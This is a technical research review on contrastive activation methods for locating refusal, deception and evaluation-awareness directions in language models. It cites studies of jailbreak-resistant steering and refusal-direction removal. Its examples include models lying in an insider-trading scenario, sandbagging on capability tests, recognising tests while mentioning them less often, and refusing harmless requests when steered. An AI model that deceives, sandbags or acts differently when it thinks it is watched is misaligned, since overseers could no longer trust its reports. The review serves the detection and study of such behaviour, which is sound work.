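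The difference and ratio versions both matched the accuracy of contrast-consistent search almost exactly on datasets where it was reliable. Where its accuracy depended on the random start, theirs fell between its best and worst results. For example, at the full stop after each answer in one dataset of general facts, contrast-consistent search ranged from 48% to 94%, while the difference version scored 89% and the ratio version 90%. The two versions performed similarly on most datasets.

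With plain PCA on the differences, the top principal component at the full stop was close to chance on three datasets, with accuracies of 51%, 53% and 56%. Subtracting the background covariance raised these to 99%, 93% and 93%. A lower-ranked component from plain PCA had already reached at least 92% on each dataset, so the information was present in the differences. The subtraction moved it to the top component, which is what contrastive PCA is meant to do.

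### When the pairs contain more than one contrast

The eigenvalues also show whether the pairs isolate a single feature. If the pairs do, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the others, as it was for a set of Amazon reviews. Schouten and Bloem found that the eigenvalues were closer in size on the datasets where contrast-consistent search was unreliable.

One of these was COPA, a test of common sense in which the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event. Two eigenvalues stood out. The direction with the largest eigenvalue predicted the correct choice only 53% of the time. Schouten and Bloem read the pairs with the most extreme scores and saw that this direction followed sentiment. For instance, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious" after "The host served dinner to his guests". The next direction predicted the correct choice 70% of the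 time, slightly better than the best of 30 runs of contrast-consistent search.

They then built a dataset with two deliberate contrasts. Each statement said that a city was or was not in a particular country, and the country was either right or wrong. The top three directions corresponded to whether the whole statement was true, whether it would be true with any "not" removed, and whether it contained a "not".

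This is a useful check for pairs meant to isolate refusal or deception, and it needs no labels, but it doesn't show which feature the pairs isolate. If the sensible choice in COPA had also always been the pleasant one, truth and sentiment would have produced a single large eigenvalue, and the dataset would have seemed to isolate one feature.

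## Do contrastive methods locate refusal better than a difference of means?

The evidence so far suggests contrastive methods do not locate refusal better than a difference of means. One study has directly compared contrastive PCA with a difference of means on refusal in language models, and the difference of means affected refusal in more of the models. But that study used an unusual background dataset, and no published study appears to have tried one designed to separate refusal from harm, topic and alarming vocabulary.

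### The standard to beat

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) calls the difference of means the most widely used way to extract a refusal direction. It became standard after Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction could raise or lower refusal rates in open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added the direction, Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning, calling the request "unethical and potentially harmful".

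When PCA was run on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the first principal component matched the difference of means after a certain layer, so the contrast between the two sets was the largest source of variation. This doesn't show that the direction isolates refusal, because the contrast also includes other differences between the two sets of prompts.

A difference of means gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position, so one must be chosen. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice without using the model's replies. It picked the candidate that best made activations for harmless prompts resemble those for harmful ones, and vice versa. The chosen directions steered the model about as well as those from the earlier selection method.

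More seriously, the labels describe the prompts rather than the replies. Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the contrast mixes the prompt's harmfulness with the model's refusal.

### Harm and refusal are different signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal using four groups of prompts: harmful and refused, harmful but answered, harmless but refused, and harmless and answered. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, clustered by whether the model refused.

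The second result could also mean that the model misjudged the harm in the unusual cases. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering harmless prompts along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgment. The evidence that the refusal direction does not is weaker, because steering towards refusal would also favour the word "No", which could hide a change in judgment.

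The signals also differ in measurements on other models. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the change in activations that accompanies refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. If a difference of means contained equal amounts of two perpendicular signals, its cosine with each would be 0.71.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports two findings that matter for contrastive methods. In OLMo 3 7B, the refusal direction was in the lowest tenth of directions by variance. At the token where refusal forms, the activations of four models effectively varied along 8 to 15 dimensions. That number was above 33 at tokens that carry the content of the request, in the three models for which the paper reports it.

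Both findings create problems for contrastive methods. Contrastive PCA with α = 1 tends to miss low-variance directions. A large α or a plain ratio favours near-constant directions, and nearly every direction is near-constant at this token. Different data probably explain why the low variance seems to contradict the PCA result from Arditi and colleagues. Half of their prompts were harmful, which adds variance along the refusal direction, while most ordinary text contains nothing for a model to refuse.

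The harm and refusal directions might not stay separate. *HARC* (2026) introduces a fine-tuning method that couples them to make models safer. In a model trained this way, they would probably be harder to tell apart with any method.

### One direction or several

Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were more consistent across categories of risk than harm directions were. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, looked at a wider range of refusals, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They computed 11 directions in Gemma 2 9B. Most pairs had cosines of 0.4–0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular.

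Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effect to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share.

Their design offers another explanation. Most of the directions subtract the same average b, computed from one pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the category averages mᵢ have nothing in common, so that b and every mᵢ, measured from a common centre, are perpendicular and equally long. Then

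cosine of (mᵢ − b) and (mⱼ − b) = |b|² / 2|b|² = 0.5

Unrelated categories would therefore have cosines in the middle of the observed range. All the directions would also push activations away from those of ordinary prompts that the model answers, which might be enough to cause refusals. Using a separate harmless pool for each category would show how much of the similarity comes from using the same pool for all of them.

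Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are enough to control refusal. They took 200 pairs of examples, subtracted the activations within each pair, and extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in three ways:

- PCA, which centres the differences first
- singular value decomposition (SVD), which does the same without centring
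- k-means clustering, which uses the centres of k clusters and reduces to the difference of means when k = 1

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and further dimensions added little. All three methods worked on Qwen, but only SVD and k-means worked on Llama. This fits the earlier point that centring paired differences can remove the concept.

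Wang, Miehling and colleagues could not reliably control refusals of harmless requests, which they obtained by instructing the model to refuse, even with five dimensions. They conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry. But they took the activations for these refusals from the end of a finished reply, and those for harmful requests from the end of the prompt. Ye and colleagues found that activations averaged over finished answers steered much less well than activations from the end of the prompt. The failure might therefore be due to the token position rather than the number of dimensions.

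The two studies agree that no single direction covers every kind of refusal. For refusals of harmful requests, any one of several different directions seems to be enough to change the behaviour. The direction found also depends on the method. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared factual questions that a model declined with ones it answered wrongly. The difference of means and a linear probe had a cosine similarity of only 0.46, and the probe was closer to the LDA direction.

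A refusal direction is also only part of the mechanism behind refusals. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that whether a model expresses a refusal depends on a separate persona direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen.

### The direct comparison

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, ran contrastive PCA on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts of matched length. Their target was the activations of a chat model. Their background was the activations of its base model, the version before instruction training, on the same prompts. They then removed the component along each direction at one layer and counted how many of 100 harmful requests the model still refused. A larger fall is stronger evidence that the direction influences refusal. These are the refusal rates, with marked falls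 in bold (the 95% interval lies entirely below the original one):

| Model | Original | Difference of means | PCA | Contrastive PCA | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 14% | **2%** | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | **68%** | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 31% | **13%** | **8%** | **9%** | 28% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 22% | **6%** | 17% | 11% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4% | 2% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
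| Gemma 2 9B | 96% | 92% | 93% | 96% | 96% |

The difference of means markedly reduced the refusal rate in three models, PCA in two and contrastive PCA in one. The average reductions were about 10, 8 and 5 percentage points, respectively. This ranking is tentative because Qwen is the only model in which the intervals for the difference of means and contrastive PCA do not overlap. Mistral v0.3 refused so few requests to begin with that no direction could have markedly reduced its refusal rate.

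Contrastive PCA found directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. On held-out prompts in four of the models, the two groups' average scores were 2.7–3.2 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.97–0.99 if the scores are normally distributed. As with the probes in earlier studies, directions that separated the prompts well did not necessarily have much influence on behaviour. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so some of the separation could reflect their source.

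Using the base model as a background is clever because both models receive the same prompts, so topic, wording and length are matched. The contrast might even remove the representation of harm, because Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo 3 already represented moral content before instruction training. But it would leave everything that instruction training changed, including how the model follows instructions and formats its answers.

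A contrastive method could also return old content as if training had added it. In OLMo 3, instruction training rotated the directions for moral content by about 40°. If the same happened in these models, a contrast that completely excluded an old direction would still leave about 43% of the variance (1 − 0.757², where 0.757 is the cosine between the old and new directions) in a direction the base model hardly used.

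The choice of α probably made the problem worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues tried eight values from 1 to 1,000 and chose 100 because it best distinguished harmful from harmless prompts on held-out data, not because of its effect on refusal. At α = 100, a direction gets a positive score only if its variance is more than 100 times as large in the chat model as in the base model. In a model like Llama, using only 1,000 prompts also leaves thousands of directions with no estimated background variance, and the method can select from these.

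The first contrastive direction had an average cosine with the difference of means of only 0.10–0.33 in four models. But in a separate test, the difference of means lay within 20° of the subspace of the top five directions in five of eight models. This suggests using the subspace to clean up the difference of means, as Contrastive Covariance Steering does, instead of relying on the first direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues did not test that.

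### "Refusal vectors" in video models

*Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues, 2025) combines a contrastive subspace with a difference of means, but uses them to remove concepts from text-to-video models. "Refusal" here means removing the concept. The model still makes a video, but a person who would have been naked, for example, appears clothed.

They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the unwanted concept and averaged the differences in activations to get a refusal vector. For contrastive PCA, they used the covariance of those differences as the target and activations from neutral prompts about things like dogs and trees as the background. They projected the refusal vector onto the resulting subspace, then changed the model's weights to suppress what remained of it.

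For pornography, 44.7% of the original model's videos were unsafe. The plain refusal vector reduced this to 18.0%, PCA to 16.9% and contrastive PCA to 13.4%. The choice of neutral prompts made little difference, with the unsafe rate on a subset of the test prompts ranging from 17.5% to 19.3% across five random samples of neutral prompts.

It is unclear whether subtracting the background caused the improvement. The method worked best with a 100-dimensional subspace, but five centred differences span at most four dimensions. The other 96 or more directions must have zero or negative eigenvalues, meaning that the weighted neutral variance along them is at least as large as the target variance. Facchiano and colleagues rank directions by singular value, which ignores the eigenvalue's sign, so the directions where neutral prompts vary most could rank near the top. Unless each prompt supplied many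 activations, the projection may have kept much of the variation it was supposed to remove.

### AlphaSteer

A background can also determine when to steer. Adding a refusal direction to every activation makes a model refuse harmless requests as well. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, keep the direction r from the difference of means but replace the fixed push with one that depends on the activation:

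h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix they learn in two steps.

1. Collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions along which they have almost no component. Restrict Δ to reading those directions, so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts.
2. Within that restriction, use regularised regression to make Δh as close as possible to r for malicious prompts.

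Because the regression has the same goal r for every malicious prompt, the solution always has the form Δ = rwᵀ, which gives

h′ = h + λ(wᵀh)r

The method combines a filter w, which detects malicious prompts, with a pattern r, which produces the refusal. Restricting w to directions that harmless prompts don't use resembles contrastive PCA with a very large α. However, Sheng and colleagues do not centre the activations first, so the filter can use a difference between the average activations for harmless and malicious prompts.

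They tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The table also shows how often the model answered harmless questions that sound harmful, and its average score on four usefulness tests, one of which uses those questions.

| Model and steering | Jailbreaks resisted | Alarming but harmless questions answered | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
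| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 48% | 92% | 67 |
| Llama, difference of means | 100% | 4% | 29 |
| Llama, AlphaSteer | 92% | 91% | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 21% | 97% | 78 |
| Qwen, difference of means | 100% | 72% | 20 |
| Qwen, AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% | 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 25% | 82% | 64 |
| Gemma, difference of means | 99% | 6% | 2 |
| Gemma, AlphaSteer | 98% | 79% | 62 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the protection with almost no loss of usefulness. The comparison somewhat favors AlphaSteer, because a weaker constant push would have caused fewer needless refusals. But AlphaSteer also beat three other methods designed to preserve usefulness. One of them, which steers only when an activation resembles those of known malicious prompts, scored zero on both mathematics tests, apparently because it misclassified the problems as malicious.

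These results are the best evidence that a background of harmless prompts helps with refusal. They do not show that the background helps locate the refusal direction, because r is still an ordinary difference of means.

### A design for refusal

These results suggest the following design, which no published study appears to have tested. The target would consist of harmful prompts, about half refused and half answered, because refusal has to vary within the target. Zhao and colleagues found harmful instructions that models answered without any jailbreak, and Joad and colleagues assembled 50 prompts for each of the four combinations of harm and refusal.

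Every prompt in the target is harmful, so centring removes the average level of harm. The prompts still differ in how alarming their wording is and how severe the harm would be. Suppose the target has variance 100 for wording, 9 for severity and 4 for refusal, and the three are uncorrelated. The table shows the variance that remains after subtracting different backgrounds with α = 1.

| Background | Wording | Severity | Refusal | First direction |
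|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests, all answered | 80 | 9 | 4 | Wording |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful, all answered | 0 | 9 | 4 | Severity |
| The same, plus a second background of harmful requests, all refused | −100 | 0 | 4 | Refusal |

The everyday requests have a wording variance of only 20, so most of the target's variation in wording remains. Harmless requests that sound harmful remove this variation, but they can't remove severity because none of them is harmful. The second background removes severity. Refusal must not vary within it, but it can consist entirely of refusals because centring removes anything constant. Tu and colleagues' method accepts two such backgrounds, and both should cover the same topics as the target.

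In practice, models probably refuse more severe requests more often, and these backgrounds cannot remove that correlation, as in the earlier example where refused prompts tended to be about weapons. Matching the refused and answered prompts for severity would work better, and would also improve the difference of means.

A contrastive method has to beat the difference of means between refused and answered prompts, which additionally requires only a label for each reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Siu and colleagues note that phrase matching misses some refusals and counts some answers as refusals, so a classifier or a human reader would be safer.

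*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that matching harmful and harmless prompts by topic made the difference between their activations about ten times smaller, and that the resulting direction had too little effect on refusal. A matched design would probably need many more prompts than the 32 per group that Joad and colleagues used. Reducing the dimensions with PCA first would be risky, because refusal may lie among the low-variance directions that PCA discards.

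The activations should come from the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. Running the same analysis at the last token of the instruction would show whether the method finds harm there instead. To compare the directions fairly, researchers could steer along each one and measure, on new sets of prompts, how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones that sound harmful, and whether it changes its answer when asked if a prompt is harmful.

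Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before replying, allow a closer match between refused and answered examples. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five replies for each chain. For some prompts, the model refused after one chain and complied after another. In a target built from these prompts, the refused and answered examples would have the same topic, wording and severity. But their activations at the end of the prompt would also be identical, so the comparison would have to use activations from the chain of thought, where wording differs again. A suitable background would be several chains for each of many prompts that the model always refuses, because the wording of the chains varies while the outcome stays the same.

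## Can they separate deception from instructions, role-play and falsehood?

A deceptive reply, unlike a refusal, can look exactly like an honest one. Suppose a model acting as a trading agent receives an insider tip, then tells its manager "I had no inside information." It may have overlooked the tip, be writing lines for a character, be following an instruction to lie, or be trying to make the manager believe something false. By Smith and colleagues' definition, only the last is strategic deception.

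What belongs in the background data depends on how deception is defined. Someone looking only for strategic deception would want errors, fiction and instructed lies in the background. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which a model lies whenever it contradicts what it consistently says as the default assistant, even if it is playing a character. The paper includes role-play because the user receives the same false content either way. Under that definition, role-play belongs in the target data, and a background full of it would remove part of the signal.

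### Why real deception is hard to label

Even standard test cases are ambiguous. In one from MASK, an honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach that nobody else knows of. When Smith and colleagues tried it, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When asked who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK counts the reply as dishonest, although the model may have treated the exchange as fiction. Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about a popular insider-trading scenario in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

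A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, whereas one follow-up question almost always ended the MASK role-play. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore be a sincere mistake rather than deception. Deception is easier to label when a model writes down a plan to deceive before replying, but a detector tested only on such cases might be detecting the written plan rather than the deception itself.

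### Probes trained on instructions

The main probe study is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describes and extends its method. Each training pair has the same reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", after two different system prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The researchers insert the reply themselves and train a linear probe to predict from the activations which prompt preceded it. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true.

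The original probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a capability test). But it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and Parrack and colleagues later found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Scores were lower on Gemma 2 9B, where Natarajan and colleagues found that the default pair of prompts averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. The pair scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince the user of something false, 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts. A score below 0.5 means that honest replies tended to be rated more deceptive than lies.

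They trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and token positions to find out which of these most affected performance. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the token positions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive. However, changing the pair changes both the prompt's wording and the intent it describes, so the result is equally consistent with a probe that responds to wording.

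They also wrote separate pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the scores raised the average to 0.797, while a single pair chosen beforehand reached 0.721. The 0.797 figure is optimistic, because the pair that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half only 45% of the time (chance would be about 6%).

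In one false alarm, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) compared activation probes with a monitor that reads only the text, using 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a language model reading the transcripts was the best detector overall. Instruction-pair probes were near chance on most of the seven datasets at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. Activations have the most to add on lies about what the model knows, where the text monitor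 failed. "I do not know" is a lie only if the model does know, and the transcript may not show that.

### When "told to lie" and "lied" are the same label

An instruction-pair probe learns which instruction the model received. With equal numbers of each instruction, this label agrees with whether the model lied at a rate of

½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the shares of replies that are lies under each instruction. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses this formula to show when the two labels become impossible to tell apart. If the model always lies when told to and never otherwise, the rate is 1, and the training data cannot show which label the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In one check, the inserted replies made no claim at all, so they could not be lies, yet probes could still tell the instructions apart.

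Models differ greatly in how often they obey instructions to deceive. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge simple statements as true or false. When told to be deceptive instead of truthful, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% correct to 10%, but Mistral 7B fell only from 96% to 92%. If we count errors as lies and use equal numbers of truthful and deceptive prompts, the instruction matches the answer about 93% of the time for Llama and 52% for Mistral. A probe trained to tell the two instructions apart in Mistral would have learned almost nothing about which answers were false.

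Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to study how the instructions change the activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. In Llama, the deceptive prompt shifted these features sharply around layers 10–15, while the truthful and neutral prompts gave similar features. The truthful and neutral prompts also differ in wording, so a change of wording alone does not seem to cause so large a shift. But the deceptive prompt asked the model to give the wrong judgment of the statement, and the shift could reflect this difference in task.

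Jayabahu's main experiment shows how aliasing can mislead. A model has a secret bit (0 or 1) that it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained by reinforcement learning to play the game, a truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the probe may have learned to predict the answer instead of the true bit. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

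This remedy requires lies that are already labelled. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and it may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt, which stated it. Even so, the experiment shows that a score far below chance is not evidence that the information is gone.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. But the model was instructed to tell all of these lies, so the probe could be detecting the instruction to lie rather than deception.

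### Role-play and the wording of a lie

Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models, some as the ordinary assistant and some as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first, the system prompt alone revealed whether an answer was true, because all the false answers and none of the true ones followed a character's prompt. To remove this cue, they put both true and false answers after the character's prompt, and many of the eight published probes they tested failed.

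True answers are usually also likely, believed by the character, and consistent with the instructions. Three further tests reversed these associations. In one example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]". Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with their instructions, passed them all.

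However, when both answers follow the same prompt, the true answer is unlikely, contradicts the character and goes against the prompt's instructions. A direction calculated from these examples would mix truth with these three properties.

Al Zami and colleagues held the reply fixed instead. They used the part of Liars' Bench in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question it has shown it can answer. Of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking only whether a reply contained a denial detected lies with an AUROC of 0.916. A fairer test used only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

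The first method took the difference in mean activations between deceptive and honest roles. The best of its three main versions scored 0.721 on the identical replies, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733. These directions mainly tracked the words of a denial. The second method compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same inserted denial. The resulting direction scored 0.793. It also beat random directions on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

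This is good evidence that a carefully matched contrast can find a signal that role-play misses. But the signal may reflect topic and form as well as knowledge, because a text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time.

The layer matters too. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested Mistral Small on the same kind of lie at two layers, one a fifth and the other two-thirds of the way through the model. The difference of means scored 0.14 at the earlier layer and 0.19 at the later one, and a linear probe scored 0.14 and 0.13. In Llama, Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe's AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 but 0.936 at layer 40. The layer-40 probe would still have been useless as a monitor at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, because it caught none of the 139 lies.

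### Truthfulness is a different target

A direction that separates true statements from false ones does not necessarily detect lying. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of statement, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026). In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes transferred well from one kind to another. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They scored about the same on a task that asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, where a true statement breaks the rules.

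A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so the datasets share a direction that training on only one does not find. In a smaller Llama model, steering along a shared direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers.

Ying and colleagues also measured how well the angle between two probes predicts whether one works on the other's data. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation, and a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%. The ordinary cosine counts thousands of dimensions that hardly affect the scores because the activations hardly vary along them. Comparisons between a contrastive direction and a difference of means should report both cosines.

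Correcting for covariance may help mostly on familiar data. On TruthfulQA, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) compared a probe with a small covariance correction to one without. Dropping the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 on the model used for training, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.82 when the probe was transferred to another model. These results are about truthfulness, and deception could behave differently.

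Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers creates another confound. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained pairs of models on correct or incorrect answers, mainly from TruthfulQA. Probes distinguished the two almost perfectly, but their performance fell to near chance when the questions were paraphrased. Probes could also detect fine-tuning itself, with an AUROC of 0.99–1.00, whatever the training data contained. If the target comes from models fine-tuned to lie, the background should include models fine-tuned on harmless data.

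### What a background could remove

Suppose the target consists of conversations in which the model has a reason to mislead someone and does so about half the time. The table shows some candidate backgrounds. The nuisance has to vary within each background, so a background made up entirely of deceptive instructions would not remove any variation related to instructions.

| Background | What it could remove | What it leaves in |
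|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | General variation in topic and style | Instruction wording, persona, falsity |
| One fixed reply after honest and deceptive instructions | Instruction wording | Persona, falsity |
| Open fiction with varied characters, all truthful | Persona and theatrical style | Instruction wording, falsity |
| A quiz containing true and false statements | Recognising a falsehood | Instruction wording, persona |
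| All four, as separate backgrounds | All of the above | Anything else that occurs only with deception, such as a hazardous topic |

The second background is the data Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to train their probe, but here its variation is subtracted. This would help if the probe responds to wording, but would remove the deception signal itself if Natarajan and colleagues are right that the probe responds to intent. The check with replies that make no claim does not show which is true, because a model might form an intent to deceive before it says anything false.

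Honest mistakes would probably work less well than a quiz as a background for falsity. A model that makes a mistake does not represent its answer as false, so its activations may not vary along a direction for statements represented as false.

No background can help with a confound that it does not contain. Suppose deception moves the activations by d, and every deceptive reply in the target also has a confound that moves them by u. Honest replies have neither. If half the replies are deceptive and the covariance is otherwise Σ,

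A = Σ + ¼(d + u)(d + u)ᵀ

If the confound never occurs in the background, then B = Σ. This is the earlier case of a concept that varies within the target, with d + u in place of d, so none of the methods can separate d from u. The data contain only their sum, so moving any amount from u to d would leave every activation unchanged. Neither more data from the same sources nor a different α would help. BasCoD, the test for a valid background, would not reveal the problem because it checks for background variation that the target lacks.

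If the confound does occur in half the background examples, without deception, then B = Σ + ¼uuᵀ. When d and u are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the top direction and d rises from 0.71 to 0.85 at α = 1. It reaches 0.92 at α = 2 if Σ is the same in every direction. A simpler method does better if the researcher can label which background examples have the confound. The difference of means in the background is then u, and subtracting it from d + u leaves exactly d, assuming the confound has the same effect in both datasets. Contrastive PCA is more useful when nobody has identified or labelled the confound.

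### The nearest tests so far

No published study appears to have tried contrastive PCA, a ratio method or neutral-component projection on deception. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) used PCA to extract a direction from prompts with a liar's template and a baseline template, but did not subtract a separate background. The two templates differ in wording, so the direction could partly reflect that difference. The original study of emotions did not publish its neutral text, so anyone who wanted to use that text for neutral-component projection would have to reconstruct it, as *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) did.

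The closest test is in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked which principal components of the training data carry over to new kinds of deception. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three other datasets. A probe using all the dimensions scored 0.706 on the model's reports about its insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. When they used labels from the test datasets to select 14 or 15 components on average, a probe still trained only on role-play scored about 0.93 and 0.83, close to a probe trained on the test data.

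The useful components were not those with the most variance, and those the original probe relied on most did not transfer. This suggests that the role-playing data contained the deception signal but that the probe relied more on cues specific to those scenarios.

Yoo and Skapars then tried to select components without using the test data. They used a language model to compare the highest- and lowest-scoring examples for each component and rate whether the difference would apply elsewhere. The 19 top-rated components gave scores of 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. Another way to select components would be to use ordinary role-play as a background dataset and rank them by how much more they vary in the deception data. This method would need to beat both scores to justify the extra work.

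## Can they separate evaluation awareness from prompt format?

Many examples of deception come from tests, so evaluation awareness could be a confound in deception data. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe to tell test prompts from real use and ran it on four deception datasets. The probe classified all of the insider-trading prompts as tests, along with 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of the prompts in a fourth dataset. In the insider-trading and sandbagging data, deceptive conversations also tended to score as more test-like than honest ones.

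How to read these figures depends on what the probe detects, which is harder to establish for evaluation awareness than for refusal or deception. Test prompts often have lettered options, a fixed layout and one correct answer. Agent tests come with their own tools and invented companies. Real requests are messier and cover different topics, and a probe could use any of these differences to distinguish tests from real requests.

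There is also no label for evaluation awareness to check the probe against. A model can recognise a test without changing its answer, and it may mistake a benchmark prompt for an ordinary question, so neither the answer nor the prompt's source shows whether the model was aware of being tested.

### What a model says about being tested

Developers mostly measure "verbalised" evaluation awareness, using another language model to read the model's reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues note in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) that system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, including the one for GPT-5.5, report these rates.

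A drop in how often models mention testing can be misleading, because they may still recognize tests when asked. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Because the institute's question itself mentions testing, the answers show only what a model can work out once someone raises the subject.

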